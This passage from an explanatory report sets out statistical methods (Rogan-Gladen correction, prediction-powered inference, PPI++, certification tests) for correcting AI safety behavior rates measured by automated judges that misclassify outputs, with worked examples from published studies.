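# Correcting AI behavior rate estimates for misclassification by automated judges

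## How a judge's mistakes distort a measured behavior rate

A behavior rate is the share of an AI model's outputs that show a given behavior, such as refusing a request, helping with a harmful one or breaking an operator's rules. Developers publish behavior rates when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare models, attacks and safeguards. Labelling thousands of outputs by hand is slow and expensive, so evaluators usually give the task to a second AI model or a classifier, called the judge. The judge's mistakes push the measured rate up or down, and the usual margin of error does not account for this shift.

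Epidemiologists met the same problem decades earlier. A screening test for a disease misses some cases and flags some healthy people, so the share of people who test positive can differ considerably from the share who are ill. Most of the terms below come from epidemiology.

### From prompts to a percentage

Evaluators write or collect prompts, the inputs to the model under test. They run each prompt several times because a language model picks its words partly at random and may refuse a request once and comply with it on the next run. The judge labels each output, called a completion, "yes" if it shows the behavior and "no" if it doesn't, and the evaluators report the percentage of "yes" labels. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes a simple case in which the company sent its model several thousand requests that violate its safety policy, in six languages, and a separate model graded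 whether Grok 4.20 assisted or refused.

Judges come in several kinds. *What Counts as Attack Success* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model on purpose to find its failures. To label outputs, 39 of the papers used specialised classifiers, 35 used language models with grading instructions, 14 searched the text for refusal phrases, and 13 used human annotators; many combined methods. Some judges return a score instead of a yes or no, so the cutoff that evaluators choose is effectively part of the judge. On one set of scores from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got an attack success rate (the share of attacks that draw out harmful output) of 4.6% with a cutoff of 3, and 1.3% when they counted only the top score.

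Evaluators want to know the behavior rate, θ (theta), which is the true share of completions that show the behavior, as careful human labelling under a stated criterion would find it. The judge gives them the flagged rate, p, which is the share of completions that it labels as showing the behavior. Anyone who reports p uncorrected is using it to estimate θ, and statisticians call p the naive estimate when it is used this way. Reporting raw judge scores without a correction or a confidence interval has become common practice, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026).

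### Misses and false flags

From here on, this report uses an invented evaluation as its example. Evaluators give a model 500 harmful requests and sample 20 completions for each, or 10,000 in total. A judge labels each completion harmful if the model helped and harmless if it did not. People then carefully label a random sample of 500 completions, and find 25 harmful and 475 harmless. The judge had labelled 20 of the 25 as harmful, along with 19 of the 475.

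| | Judge flags it | Judge leaves it unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans find it harmful | 20 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives, or misses) | 25 |
| Humans find it harmless | 19 (false positives, or false flags) | 456 (true negatives) | 475 |
| Total | 39 | 461 | 500 |

The 500 completions with both a human label and a judge label form the calibration set, of size m. The other 9,500 have only a judge label and form the judge-only set, of size n. Several papers call the judge-only set the test set.

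Four numbers describe the judge:

- **Sensitivity (q1)** is the share of completions with the behavior that the judge flags: 20 of 25, or 0.80.
- **Specificity (q0)** is the share of completions without the behavior that it leaves unflagged: 456 of 475, or 0.96.
- **The false-positive rate** is one minus the specificity, here 0.04.
- **Youden's J** is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.76.

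W. J. Youden proposed J in 1950 as a summary of a diagnostic test's performance. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that flags 30% of harmful completions and also 30% of harmless ones has a J of 0, because the completions it flags are no more likely to be harmful than the ones it doesn't.

J is more useful here than percentage agreement with humans because, when a behavior is rare, even a judge that never detects it can have high agreement. The judge in the example agrees with the human labellers on 476 of 500 completions (95.2%). A judge that never flagged anything would agree with them on 475 (95.0%), but its J would be 0.

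Nearly half of the flags in the example (19 of 39) are false, even though the judge wrongly flags only one harmless completion in 25. Harmless completions outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1, so a low error rate on harmless completions produces about as many flags as a high detection rate on harmful ones.

"Positive" here always means the behavior is present, even when the behavior is bad. Not every source follows this convention. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counts a correct answer as positive, and Anthropic reported in July 2026 that 96.34% of Claude Opus 5's responses were harmless in one configuration. Converting such figures to a rate of failure or harm means replacing θ with 1 − θ and p with 1 − p, and swapping sensitivity with specificity. The Claude Opus 5 figure becomes a harmful response rate of 3.66%. Youden's J stays the same.

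### The flagged-rate equation

The link between the flagged rate and the true rate takes a few lines of arithmetic. A share θ of all completions is harmful, and the judge flags a fraction q1 of them, which contributes θ·q1 to the flagged rate. The remaining share, 1 − θ, is harmless, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction 1 − q0 of it. Adding the two gives

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

With θ = 0.05 and the error rates above, p = 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.078, which matches the 39 flags among 500 completions in the table.

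Subtracting θ from both sides gives the error of the naive estimate, its bias:

p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − q0) − θ(1 − q1).

On the right stand the false flags minus the misses, each as a share of all completions. In the example that is 19 minus 5, or 14 completions in 500, so the judge overstates the rate by 2.8 percentage points. The bias vanishes when false flags and misses are equally common, and solving for that case gives a crossing point at

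θ = (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1).

Below this value the naive estimate is too high and above it too low, as Lee and colleagues show for accuracy scores. For the judge in the example the crossing point is 0.04 / 0.24, or about 16.7%. The same judge would produce these flagged rates on models with different true rates:

| True behavior rate (θ) | Expected flagged rate (p) | Bias in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
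| 0% | 4.0% | +4.0 |
| 1% | 4.8% | +3.8 |
| 5% | 7.8% | +2.8 |
| 16.7% | 16.7% | 0 |
| 50% | 42.0% | −8.0 |
| 90% | 72.4% | −17.6 |

A model that never gives harmful help still gets a flagged rate of 4%, and one that always does gets 80%. Flagged rates therefore span 76 points, which is J, while true rates span 100. Differences between models shrink by the same factor. If two models have true rates of 5% and 10%, their flagged rates are 7.8% and 11.6%, a gap of 3.8 points instead of 5. This assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both models' completions.

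For many judges, rare behaviors fall below the crossing point, so the measured rate is too high. When a behavior is rare, nearly every completion could be falsely flagged and hardly any could be missed. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, has a judge that flags too much, so its documentation describes the raw flagged rate as a biased estimate of the true violation rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also reports that automated judges considerably overstate the success of attacks when humans check the outputs. However, its human labels cover only outputs that a judge had already flagged, so they can reveal that judge's false flags but not its misses. On their own, they cannot show whether the judge overstates or understates the rate overall.

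A judge can also understate a low behavior rate. A judge that flags only blatant cases can have a crossing point near 1%, so it would underestimate a true rate of 5%. Wan and colleagues found errors in both directions when different judges scored the same text. They attacked two older open models from Meta, Llama-2 and Llama-3, with 520 harmful requests each, and the paper's first author labelled all 1,040 responses under a written guideline. By those labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of the Llama-2 responses and 5.0% of the Llama-3 responses. Eight automated judges gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%.

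The counts behind these percentages follow the false-flags-minus-misses rule. The human labels contain 48 successes, or 4.6% of the 1,040 responses:

- Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 missed 3 of the successes and added 20 false flags, for a rate of 6.3%.
- The classifier from the HarmBench benchmark missed 21 and added 6, for a rate of 3.2%.
- OpenAI's Moderation tool missed 35 and added 45, for a rate of 5.6%.

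Of these three judges, the Moderation tool comes closest to the human rate, although it found only 13 of the 48 successes. It came close because it happened to make almost equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, which may not cancel on another set of completions. A flagged rate that looks right is therefore weak evidence of a good judge. A single annotator supplied the human labels, and Wan and colleagues treat them as one explicit reference point rather than as the truth, but the spread among the judges does not depend on that annotator.

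### Why more completions do not help

Any rate estimated from a finite sample also has random error. The standard error measures the typical size of this error, which is roughly how far estimates from repeated samples of the same size would fall from their long-run average. A 95% confidence interval is a range, often the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, computed by a procedure meant to capture the true value in 95% of such samples. The procedure's coverage is the percentage of samples in which it actually captures that value.

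The judge in the example flags 779 of the 9,500 completions in the judge-only set, or 8.2%. (The 7.8% in the calibration set differs from this by chance.) The standard error of a simple share is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, here 0.28 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 7.6% to 8.8%. The 500 human labels give an estimate of 5%. Their interval is much wider because the sample is smaller, but it runs from about 3.1% to 6.9% and still does not overlap the judge's.

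When the flagged rate differs from the behavior rate, collecting more completions makes the naive interval less likely to contain the behavior rate. With a hundred times as many completions and the same share flagged, the interval would shrink to within 0.06 points of 8.2%, the flagged rate. The gap between the flagged rate and the behavior rate depends on q1, q0 and θ, none of which changes with the number of completions. Lee and colleagues simulated the naive interval with a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. They tested 21 true accuracies between 0 and 100%, with 10,000 runs of 1,000 judged answers at each. The coverage of the naive 95% interval was close to zero at all but a few of these accuracies. The exceptions should be near 75%, the crossing point for that judge.

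Developers often report margins narrow enough for judge errors to matter. Anthropic reported its 96.34% for Claude Opus 5 with a margin of ±0.16%. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in a hundred, that error alone would move such a rate by almost one percentage point, six times the reported margin. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of attacks that the model refused, and elsewhere cautions against comparing safety scores with those in earlier cards, partly because the graders change over time. The flagged-rate equation explains this caution, since a new judge has a new sensitivity and specificity, which can change p even if the model's behavior stays the same.

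The standard errors above treat completions as independent draws, and the example keeps that simplification until the section on clustering. In practice, completions from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, both in behavior and in how the judge errs on them. This is called prompt clustering, and it usually makes the true uncertainty larger than the simple formula gives.

### Three positions on what to report

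An evaluator with a calibration set can do better than the naive estimate. But Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the calibration set alone gives an estimate with high variance, while the judge's labels alone give a biased one. Human labels are also the expensive part, so evaluators have a reason to measure a judge's error rates on one model's completions and reuse them to correct another model's rate. One of the main disputes is whether this reuse, which Fiedler calls shared calibration, is safe.

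One approach is to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then solve the flagged-rate equation for the true rate θ. The result is the Rogan-Gladen estimate, which comes from a 1978 paper on disease screening.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) instead subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set from the flagged rate. A variant called PPI++ also weights the judge's labels by a factor λ (lambda), chosen to minimise the variance of the estimate.

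Those who prefer to rely mainly on human labels report the human-only estimate and accept its wider interval. This estimate is the share of human-labelled completions with the behavior, which is 25 of 500 in the example.

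## The case for measuring the judge's error rates and inverting them

Supporters of the Rogan-Gladen estimate treat an AI judge like a medical screening test, measuring how often it errs and correcting for those errors. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1978, for a test whose error rates are known. Researchers usually have to estimate those rates from a limited number of people whose true condition they know, which adds uncertainty. In 2014, Lang and Reiczigel published a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty in a journal of veterinary medicine. Lee and colleagues applied the formula and the interval to AI judges in a paper first circulated in 2025 and revised in February 2026.

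Anyone who has a published flagged rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity can apply the correction without seeing the completions. Sensitivity and specificity also show whether a judge mostly misses harmful completions or mostly flags harmless ones, so an evaluator can replace the judge or rewrite its instructions accordingly. Harmful completions can be more common in the calibration set than among the completions under test, because the formula uses the calibration set only to estimate the judge's error rates, but those rates must be the same on both.

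### Solving for the true rate

Regrouping the flagged-rate equation gives

p = (1 − q0) + θ(q0 + q1 − 1).

The bracket in the second term is Youden's J. Subtracting 1 − q0 from both sides and dividing by J leaves the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / J.

The judge in the example flagged 8.2% of the judge-only set, but it would flag about 4% even if every completion were harmless. Dividing the remaining 4.2 points by 0.76 gives a behavior rate of 5.5%, which is much closer than the naive 8.2% to the 5% that people found in the calibration set.

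With the judge's true sensitivity and specificity, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated samples. Using measured values introduces a small bias, mainly because the estimate is divided by the measured J. Lee and colleagues approximate this bias for a judge whose sensitivity and specificity both equal q, and a calibration set with equal numbers of both kinds of completion. The bias is smaller than that of the naive estimate once the set holds more than about 2q/(2q − 1)² completions, which is 9 when q is 0.7 and 110 when q is 0.55. For any judge worth using, then, the bias is a minor problem and the variance is a larger one.

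### Three sources of uncertainty

The estimate depends on three measured quantities: the flagged rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. Lee and colleagues combine their errors with the delta method, which treats a formula as a straight line in the neighbourhood of the estimate. If a small change in one input moves the result s times as far, that input contributes s² times its own variance. For the Rogan-Gladen formula the slopes are 1/J for p, (1 − θ)/J for q0 and −θ/J for q1. Writing m0 for the number of harmless completions in the calibration set and m1 for the number of harmful ones, the three contributions add up to

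Var(θ) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J².

In the example, m0 is 475 and m1 is 25:

| Source of error | Standard error from this source alone, in points | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate (9,500 judge-only completions) | 0.37 | 8% |
| Specificity (475 harmless completions) | 1.12 | 72% |
| Sensitivity (25 harmful completions) | 0.58 | 20% |
| All three together | 1.31 | 100% |

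The standard error is thus about 1.3 percentage points, more than four times the 0.28 points from the naive calculation. Even an unlimited judge-only set would only reduce it to 1.26 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 500 human labels.

A single label in the calibration set can noticeably change the estimate. If the judge had raised one fewer false flag, the estimate would have been 5.8% instead of 5.5%, and one fewer miss would have lowered it by about as much. Specificity still accounts for most of the variance, because the number of false flags typically varies by about 4 either way from one calibration set to the next, while the number of misses varies by about 2.

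### The adjusted interval

The usual 95% interval here is 3.0% to 8.1%, but it is unreliable when the counts are small. If the judge had caught all 25 harmful completions, its measured sensitivity would be 1 and the sensitivity term in the variance would be zero, even though a judge that catches all 25 could still miss others.

Lee and colleagues follow Lang and Reiczigel in adding a few imaginary observations before they calculate. To each of the two groups in the calibration set they add one completion that the judge labels correctly and one that it labels wrongly. In the example, the sensitivity becomes 21/27, or 0.778, and the specificity 457/477, or 0.958. To the judge-only set they add about two flagged and two unflagged completions. They recompute the estimate and the variance from these adjusted values. Finally they shift the centre of the interval by

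2 × 1.96² × [ θ·q1(1 − q1)/m1 − (1 − θ)·q0(1 − q0)/m0 ],

with the adjusted values throughout, and cut off whatever falls below 0 or above 1.

In the example, this gives an interval from 3.0% to 8.4%, about five times as wide as the naive interval. The 500 human labels alone give a narrower interval, from 3.1% to 6.9%, so this judge's 9,500 extra labels have not made the estimate more precise.

### Simulations and a test on human votes

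Lee and colleagues tested the adjusted interval in the same simulation that showed how badly the naive interval performs. The judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. To the 1,000 judged answers in each run, they added a calibration set of 200 answers, half of them correct. The adjusted interval's coverage stayed close to 95% at every true accuracy they tried. Results were similar for other combinations of sensitivity and specificity and for calibration sets of 500.

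The intervals reach this coverage because they are wide. At a true accuracy of 50%, the variance formula implies an interval about 21 percentage points wide in this setup. The simulation also satisfies the method's main assumptions, because the simulated judge errs independently on each answer and at the same rates in both sets.

For a test on real data, the same team turned to Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They estimated the win rates of six older models, with the users' votes as the truth and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In each of 100 trials they drew a random 10% of the comparisons as the calibration set and used the rest as the test set. The naive win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals performed as follows:

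| Model | Coverage | Average interval length in points |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B | 96% | 19.3 |
| Claude-v1 | 95% | 26.2 |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 97% | 25.6 |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 99% | 26.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | 99% | 17.8 |

For every model, the intervals contain the true win rate at least as often as the target requires, though they are sometimes wider than necessary. They are also too wide for many comparisons. With an interval 26 points wide, a measured win rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 47% to 73%. Because both sets came from a random split of the same votes, the judge's error rates could differ between them only by chance. The test therefore supports the arithmetic but doesn't show whether error rates measured in one setting hold in another.

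### Certifying that a rate is below a limit

Sometimes evaluators need to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and a yes or no is more useful than a percentage. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the same arithmetic to this decision. Its test starts by assuming that the model's failure rate is at or above a chosen limit, and certifies the model only if the data provide strong enough evidence against that assumption. The test is designed to limit the probability of certifying an unsafe model to 5%.

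The test has two steps. Evaluators first translate the limit, L, into a limit on the flagged rate with the flagged-rate equation:

L′ = (1 − q0) + J·L.

They then lower L′ to allow for chance, including chance in the calibration set:

cutoff = L′ − 1.645 × √[ L′(1 − L′)/n + (1 − L)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + L²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ].

The square root contains the three sources of error from the variance formula. They are not divided by J² because the comparison is on the scale of the flagged rate. A model passes if its flagged rate is below the cutoff.

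Suppose the limit in the example is 5%. This corresponds to a flagged rate of 7.8%, which the allowance for chance lowers to about 6.2%. The model's flagged rate is 8.2%, so it fails. To pass, it would have needed a corrected rate below about 2.9%.

Much of that margin is there because the judge's error rates aren't known exactly. If they were, the cutoff would be 7.3%, which corresponds to a corrected rate of 4.4%. Feng and colleagues prove that, for large judge-only sets, a test with measured error rates always fails more safe models than one with known rates. They call the difference the oracle gap, and it can be large. For example, if a model has a true rate of 2% and the calibration set has 10 harmful and 490 harmless completions, their formulas show that the test with measured error rates certifies the model about two times in three, while the test with known rates almost always certifies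 it.

Feng and colleagues' theorem bounds the probability of a false certification at 5% plus a remainder that shrinks as the judge-only set and both parts of the calibration set grow. This is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee they describe. They acknowledge that the normal approximation behind the theorem may lose precision when the calibration set is extremely small or failures are rare, and safety evaluations often involve rare failures.

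They tried the test on three public datasets. Two of them, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, contain online comments with human labels for toxicity or hate speech. Small language models classified the comments, and a larger model judged each classification by agreeing or disagreeing with it. A wrong classification counted as a failure. The third dataset, SafeRLHF, is closer to a safety evaluation. Its failures were unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and the judges were Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

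On all three, false certifications stayed near the 5% target. With a reliable judge, the test certified considerably more safe models than a test on the human labels alone. The paper derives a condition on the judge's quality that predicts this gain. The advantage disappeared when the judge was poor. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better than this test, especially with a poor judge, and no practical method matched the test with known error rates. Feng and colleagues accept the loss of power because their method shows evaluators how the judge errs. On Jigsaw, for example, they could see that combining several grading prompts raised sensitivity and reduced false positives, which made certification easier.

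They also publish four small calibration sets in which their test and the human-only test disagreed. All four come from the same judge and the same hate speech classifier, whose true error rate is 41%, and each has 25 human labels. The judge flagged about 44% of the large judge-labelled set in every case. Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to the published figures gives:

| Calibration set | Errors found by human labels | Measured false-positive rate | Corrected error rate |
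|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 25 (32%) | 53% | −17% |
| 2 | 3 of 25 (12%) | 0% | 44% |
| 3 | 6 of 25 (24%) | 16% | 41% |
| 4 | 12 of 25 (48%) | 8% | 39% |

In three of the four cases, the corrected estimate is within three percentage points of the true rate. In the first, an unlucky sample made the judge look far worse than it is. As a result, the corrected test certified a classifier as meeting a 30% error limit when it is wrong 41% of the time, while the human-only test did not. In the second set, only the human-only test gave a false certification. Feng and colleagues picked these sets because the tests disagreed on them, so they are weak evidence of how often such errors happen. They do show how inaccurate a false-positive rate can be when it is estimated from about 20 labels.

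### Negative estimates and weak judges

The Rogan-Gladen estimate of the error rate is −17%, which is impossible. The certification test doesn't reveal this because it compares flagged rates without computing the corrected rate. An evaluator who also calculated the corrected rate would have known that something was wrong.

The estimate is negative whenever the flagged rate in the judge-only set is lower than the false-positive rate measured in the calibration set. For rare behaviors the two rates are close, so chance can easily reverse their order. If the true rate in the example were 1%, the expected flagged rate would be 4.8%, against a false-positive rate of 4%. The estimate's standard error would be about 1.2 percentage points, and roughly one estimate in five would be negative. About 0.7% of calibration sets would contain no harmful completions, which would leave the sensitivity undefined.

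Ravikumar ran into this problem in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (August 2026), an audit of how often four language models recommended films, toys and local businesses that were outside a given catalog. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each item was in the catalog, and Ravikumar labelled 201 items by hand to check the judge. For films, the judge classified between 0.6% and 2.7% of each model's recommendations as outside the catalog. After the Rogan-Gladen correction, three of the four rates were negative.

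Ravikumar attributes this to having only three out-of-catalog films among the hand-labelled items, but the published figures suggest a different cause. If being outside the catalog is the behavior, those three films determine the judge's sensitivity, and the judge got all of them right. Its only error on films was to flag one of the 40 that were in the catalog. That error sets the measured false-positive rate at 2.5%, which is higher than the flagged rates of 0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0%, so the correction makes all three negative. Forty labels are far too few to measure a false-positive rate when the behavior may occur in 1% of cases.

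The correction was more usable for toys, where about half of the recommendations were outside the catalog. It widened the range of the four models' rates from 49.3–61.0% to 44.4–65.4%. Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result.

Software often replaces a negative estimate with zero, as Lee and colleagues' published code does. This is reasonable for the ends of an interval, but doing it to the estimate itself hides useful information. A reported rate of 0% looks like evidence of a very safe model when it may reflect one unlucky false flag. When the true rate is near zero, an unbiased estimate will sometimes fall below zero, so a slightly negative estimate doesn't mean the method has failed. The upper end of the interval can still be informative.

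A weak judge causes a different kind of trouble, because the division by J magnifies every error in the numerator. The following standard errors come from the variance formula, with a true rate of 5% and the set sizes of the example:

| Sensitivity and specificity (equal) | Youden's J | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.7 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 3.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 5.3 |
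| 0.60 | 0.20 | 11.2 |

The last row is too optimistic because the delta method assumes that the measured J is close to the true one. With only 25 harmful completions per calibration set, about one set in forty would give this judge a measured J of zero or less, making it look no better than chance. When the measured J is just above zero, the formula divides by a tiny number and can return almost any value.

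### Putting bounds on the error rates

Defenders of the approach reply that the trouble comes from taking the measured error rates at face value. An evaluator with only 25 labels shouldn't believe an estimate that a capable judge falsely flags 53% of good outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes constrained maximum likelihood, which keeps the two error rates within plausible bounds.

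Maximum likelihood estimates θ, q1 and q0 together by choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. Each completion in the calibration set is a hit with probability θ·q1, a miss with probability θ(1 − q1), a false flag with probability (1 − θ)(1 − q0) or a true negative with probability (1 − θ)q0. Each completion in the judge-only set is flagged with probability p, given by the flagged-rate equation, and not flagged with probability 1 − p. The method multiplies the probabilities of all the observed outcomes and searches for the values that maximize the product, while keeping q1 and q0 within their bounds.

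Even without bounds, maximum likelihood uses the data better than the Rogan-Gladen formula. The formula takes only the two error rates from the calibration set and does not use the share of harmful completions in it, which was 25 of 500. When the calibration set is a random sample of the completions under test, that share is direct evidence about θ. In the example, maximum likelihood without bounds gives 5.2%, with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the Rogan-Gladen formula.

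Shen and colleagues derive the bounds from the calibration set. For each error rate, they take the range that contains the true value with 75% probability, given the labels and no prior opinion. In the example, these ranges are about 0.69 to 0.87 for sensitivity and 3.2% to 5.3% for the false-positive rate. The best-fitting values lie inside both ranges, so the bounds have no effect. They take effect when the judge-only set moves the estimated error rates away from what the human labels suggest, which happens more often when there are few labels.

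The measured gains are modest. On Jigsaw and SafeRLHF, the bounded method had up to about 9% lower mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) than the best competing methods of similar complexity. A second version groups completions by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. It reduced the error by up to 23% on Jigsaw and by more than 30% on SafeRLHF. The largest gains came with the fewest human labels. However, the experiments did not measure how often a confidence interval contains the true rate. The theory also covers only error rates fixed at a single value, and does not account for using the same labels both to set the bounds and to fit the model.

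Evaluators can also take bounds from outside knowledge. When Feng and colleagues did this, their certification test passed more safe models, mainly with fewer than 50 human labels. But they centred their tightest bounds on the judge's true error rates, which no evaluator would know, so the benefit in practice is likely to be smaller. They warn that wrong bounds can raise the number of false certifications.

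Shen and colleagues show that if wrong bounds make the method fix an error rate at the wrong value, the estimate stays biased however much data evaluators collect. When a behavior is rare, nearly all of this bias comes from the false-positive rate. An error in the sensitivity counts in proportion to the behavior rate θ, and an error in the false-positive rate counts in proportion to 1 − θ. At a behavior rate of 5%, a one-point error in the false-positive rate therefore causes 19 times as much bias as a one-point error in the sensitivity.

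Bounds also don't fix the method at very low rates. Shen and colleagues simulated a behavior with a true rate of 1% and an excellent judge, with sensitivity and specificity of 0.99. With 25 human labels, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was 12 percentage points. With 100 labels it was still nearly 8 points, whereas always estimating zero would give an error of only 1 point. The average estimate was about 2%, so most runs must have come close to the true rate while a few were far off. At a true rate of 2%, the typical error with the same judge and 100 labels was only 1.2 points. A calibration set of 100 contains on average one harmful completion in the first case and two in the second, too few in either case to measure a judge's sensitivity.

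## The case for correcting the judge's average error with human labels

Supporters of prediction-powered inference (PPI) argue that evaluators can correct a rate without measuring the judge's sensitivity or specificity. They only need the judge's average error, which they can estimate from a random sample of human-labelled completions. In the example, the judge made 19 false flags and 5 misses in the calibration set, so it overstated the rate there by 2.8 percentage points. The correction would be the same if it had made 14 false flags and no misses.

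Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (PPI). They wrote for scientists in fields such as astronomy and ecology who have a machine-learning system's predictions for a large dataset and real measurements for a small part of it. PPI uses both and makes no assumptions about the system that supplies the predictions. This is attractive for AI judges because nobody has a good theory of how they err.

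### Subtracting the average error

The PPI estimate is the flagged rate in the judge-only set, minus the judge's average error in the calibration set:

θ = (flagged rate, judge-only set) − (flagged rate, calibration set − human rate, calibration set).

In the example this is 8.2% − (7.8% − 5.0%) = 5.4%. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the bracket the rectifier.

The estimate is unbiased if the calibration set is a random sample from the same population as the judge-only set. Over repeated samples, the flagged rate then averages p in both sets and the human rate in the calibration set averages θ. The bracket therefore averages p − θ, and the estimate averages p − (p − θ) = θ. The proof does not use the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and it holds for samples of any size, whereas the Rogan-Gladen estimate has a small bias because it divides by a measured J.

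PPI is right on average even when the judge's flags carry no information. If the judge flags everything, its flagged rate is 100% in both sets, the two rates cancel, and PPI returns the human rate of 5.0%. If the judge tosses a fair coin, PPI is still right on average, but the tosses add noise. With the set sizes of the example, the standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the human labels alone. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives no estimate in either case, because J is zero.

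The variance has one term for each set:

Var(θ) = p(1 − p)/n + [ d − (p − θ)² ] / m.

Here d is the share of completions on which the judge and the human labeller disagree, which equals (1 − θ)(1 − q0) + θ(1 − q1). The judge's error on one completion is +1 for a false flag, −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The squared error therefore averages d, and subtracting the square of the average error gives the variance. In practice evaluators compute this variance directly from the 500 errors, without estimating q0 or q1. The judge in the example disagrees with the human labeller on 24 of 500 completions (4.8%). The standard error is about 1.0 point, and the 95% interval runs from 3.4% to 7.4%. As with Rogan-Gladen, more than nine tenths of the variance comes from the human-labelled set, but PPI does not divide by J, so a weak judge increases the standard error less.

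### What "random sample" requires

PPI requires nothing of the judge, but it restricts which completions people can label. In their review *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) list as the method's first assumption that the labelled and unlabelled data come from the same population. The choice of which completions to label therefore must not depend on how the judge or the model behaved.

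If the evaluators in the example had labelled only completions that the judge flagged, about 19 in 39 would have been false flags. The judge's average error among them would be +49 points, and PPI would put the behavior rate below −40%. A less obvious mistake is to add extra harmful completions to the calibration set to measure sensitivity well. With 250 harmful and 250 harmless completions, this judge would miss 50 and falsely flag 10, for an average error of −8 points, and PPI would return 16.2%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate, which is valid for such a sample, would still be 5.5%. Evaluators who know each completion's chance of being labelled can correct PPI by weighting the labelled completions accordingly, and Song and colleagues describe several ways to do this.

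They also assume that the prediction system has not learned from the labelled data. When they predicted house prices from satellite images and used the same houses to train the predictor and to correct it, its errors looked smaller than they were, and the confidence intervals were too narrow. An evaluator who keeps rewriting a judge's instructions until it agrees with the calibration set runs the same risk. The evaluator can avoid this by drawing fresh labels for the correction, or by splitting the labelled set, tuning the judge on one part, measuring its error on the other, and then swapping the parts.

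The judge must also stay the same. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that providers often update language models without notice. If one version grades the calibration set and a later version grades the rest, the first version's average error may not apply to the second.

### An estimator from the 1970s

Mozer shows that the PPI estimate of an average is algebraically identical to the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976 for survey sampling. Survey statisticians often have a rough value for everyone in a population, such as from administrative records, and an accurate but costly measurement for a few. Mozer complains that the PPI literature does not fully acknowledge this connection to survey sampling, but the original PPI paper does name the difference estimator as the source of its formula for averages.

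Statisticians who study missing data reached a similar result. In their terms, the human label is missing for 95% of the completions in the example, and the judge's label helps to fill it in. According to *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008), Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao independently proposed a more general version of the survey estimator in 1994. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) traces the idea to nearly century-old work on double sampling, in which researchers take a cheap measurement on a large sample and an expensive one on a small part of it.

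PPI mainly adds extensions of the correction to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, support for any black-box predictor, and easy-to-use software. A behavior rate is a plain average and needs none of the extensions, so evaluators can rely on fifty years of survey theory to correct it.

That theory also distinguishes two quantities that evaluations tend to conflate: the harmful share of these 10,000 completions, and the rate at which the model would give harmful help if evaluators drew new completions in the same way. The estimate is practically the same for both. The standard error is slightly smaller for the first, about 0.95 points instead of 1.0, because the judge has already labelled every completion in question and the only uncertainty comes from the missing human labels. Claims about a model, rather than a batch of its output, require the larger standard error.

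### PPI++: giving the judge less weight

Moving the terms of the PPI estimate around gives

θ = human rate + (flagged rate, judge-only set − flagged rate, calibration set),

or 5.0% + (8.2% − 7.8%). The judge flagged a slightly smaller share of the calibration set than of the judge-only set. That suggests that the calibration set, by bad luck, contains slightly too few harmful completions, so the human rate is probably a little low. PPI adds the whole 0.4-point gap. But nearly half of this judge's flags are false, so 0.4 points of missing flags do not imply 0.4 points of missing harm.

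Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) therefore put a weight λ on the gap in *PPI++*:

θ = human rate + λ × (flagged rate, judge-only set − flagged rate, calibration set).

A λ of 0 gives the human-only estimate and a λ of 1 gives PPI. Since the bracket averages zero over repeated samples, any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, even with a biased judge, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) also stresses. The choice of λ affects only the variance, which is

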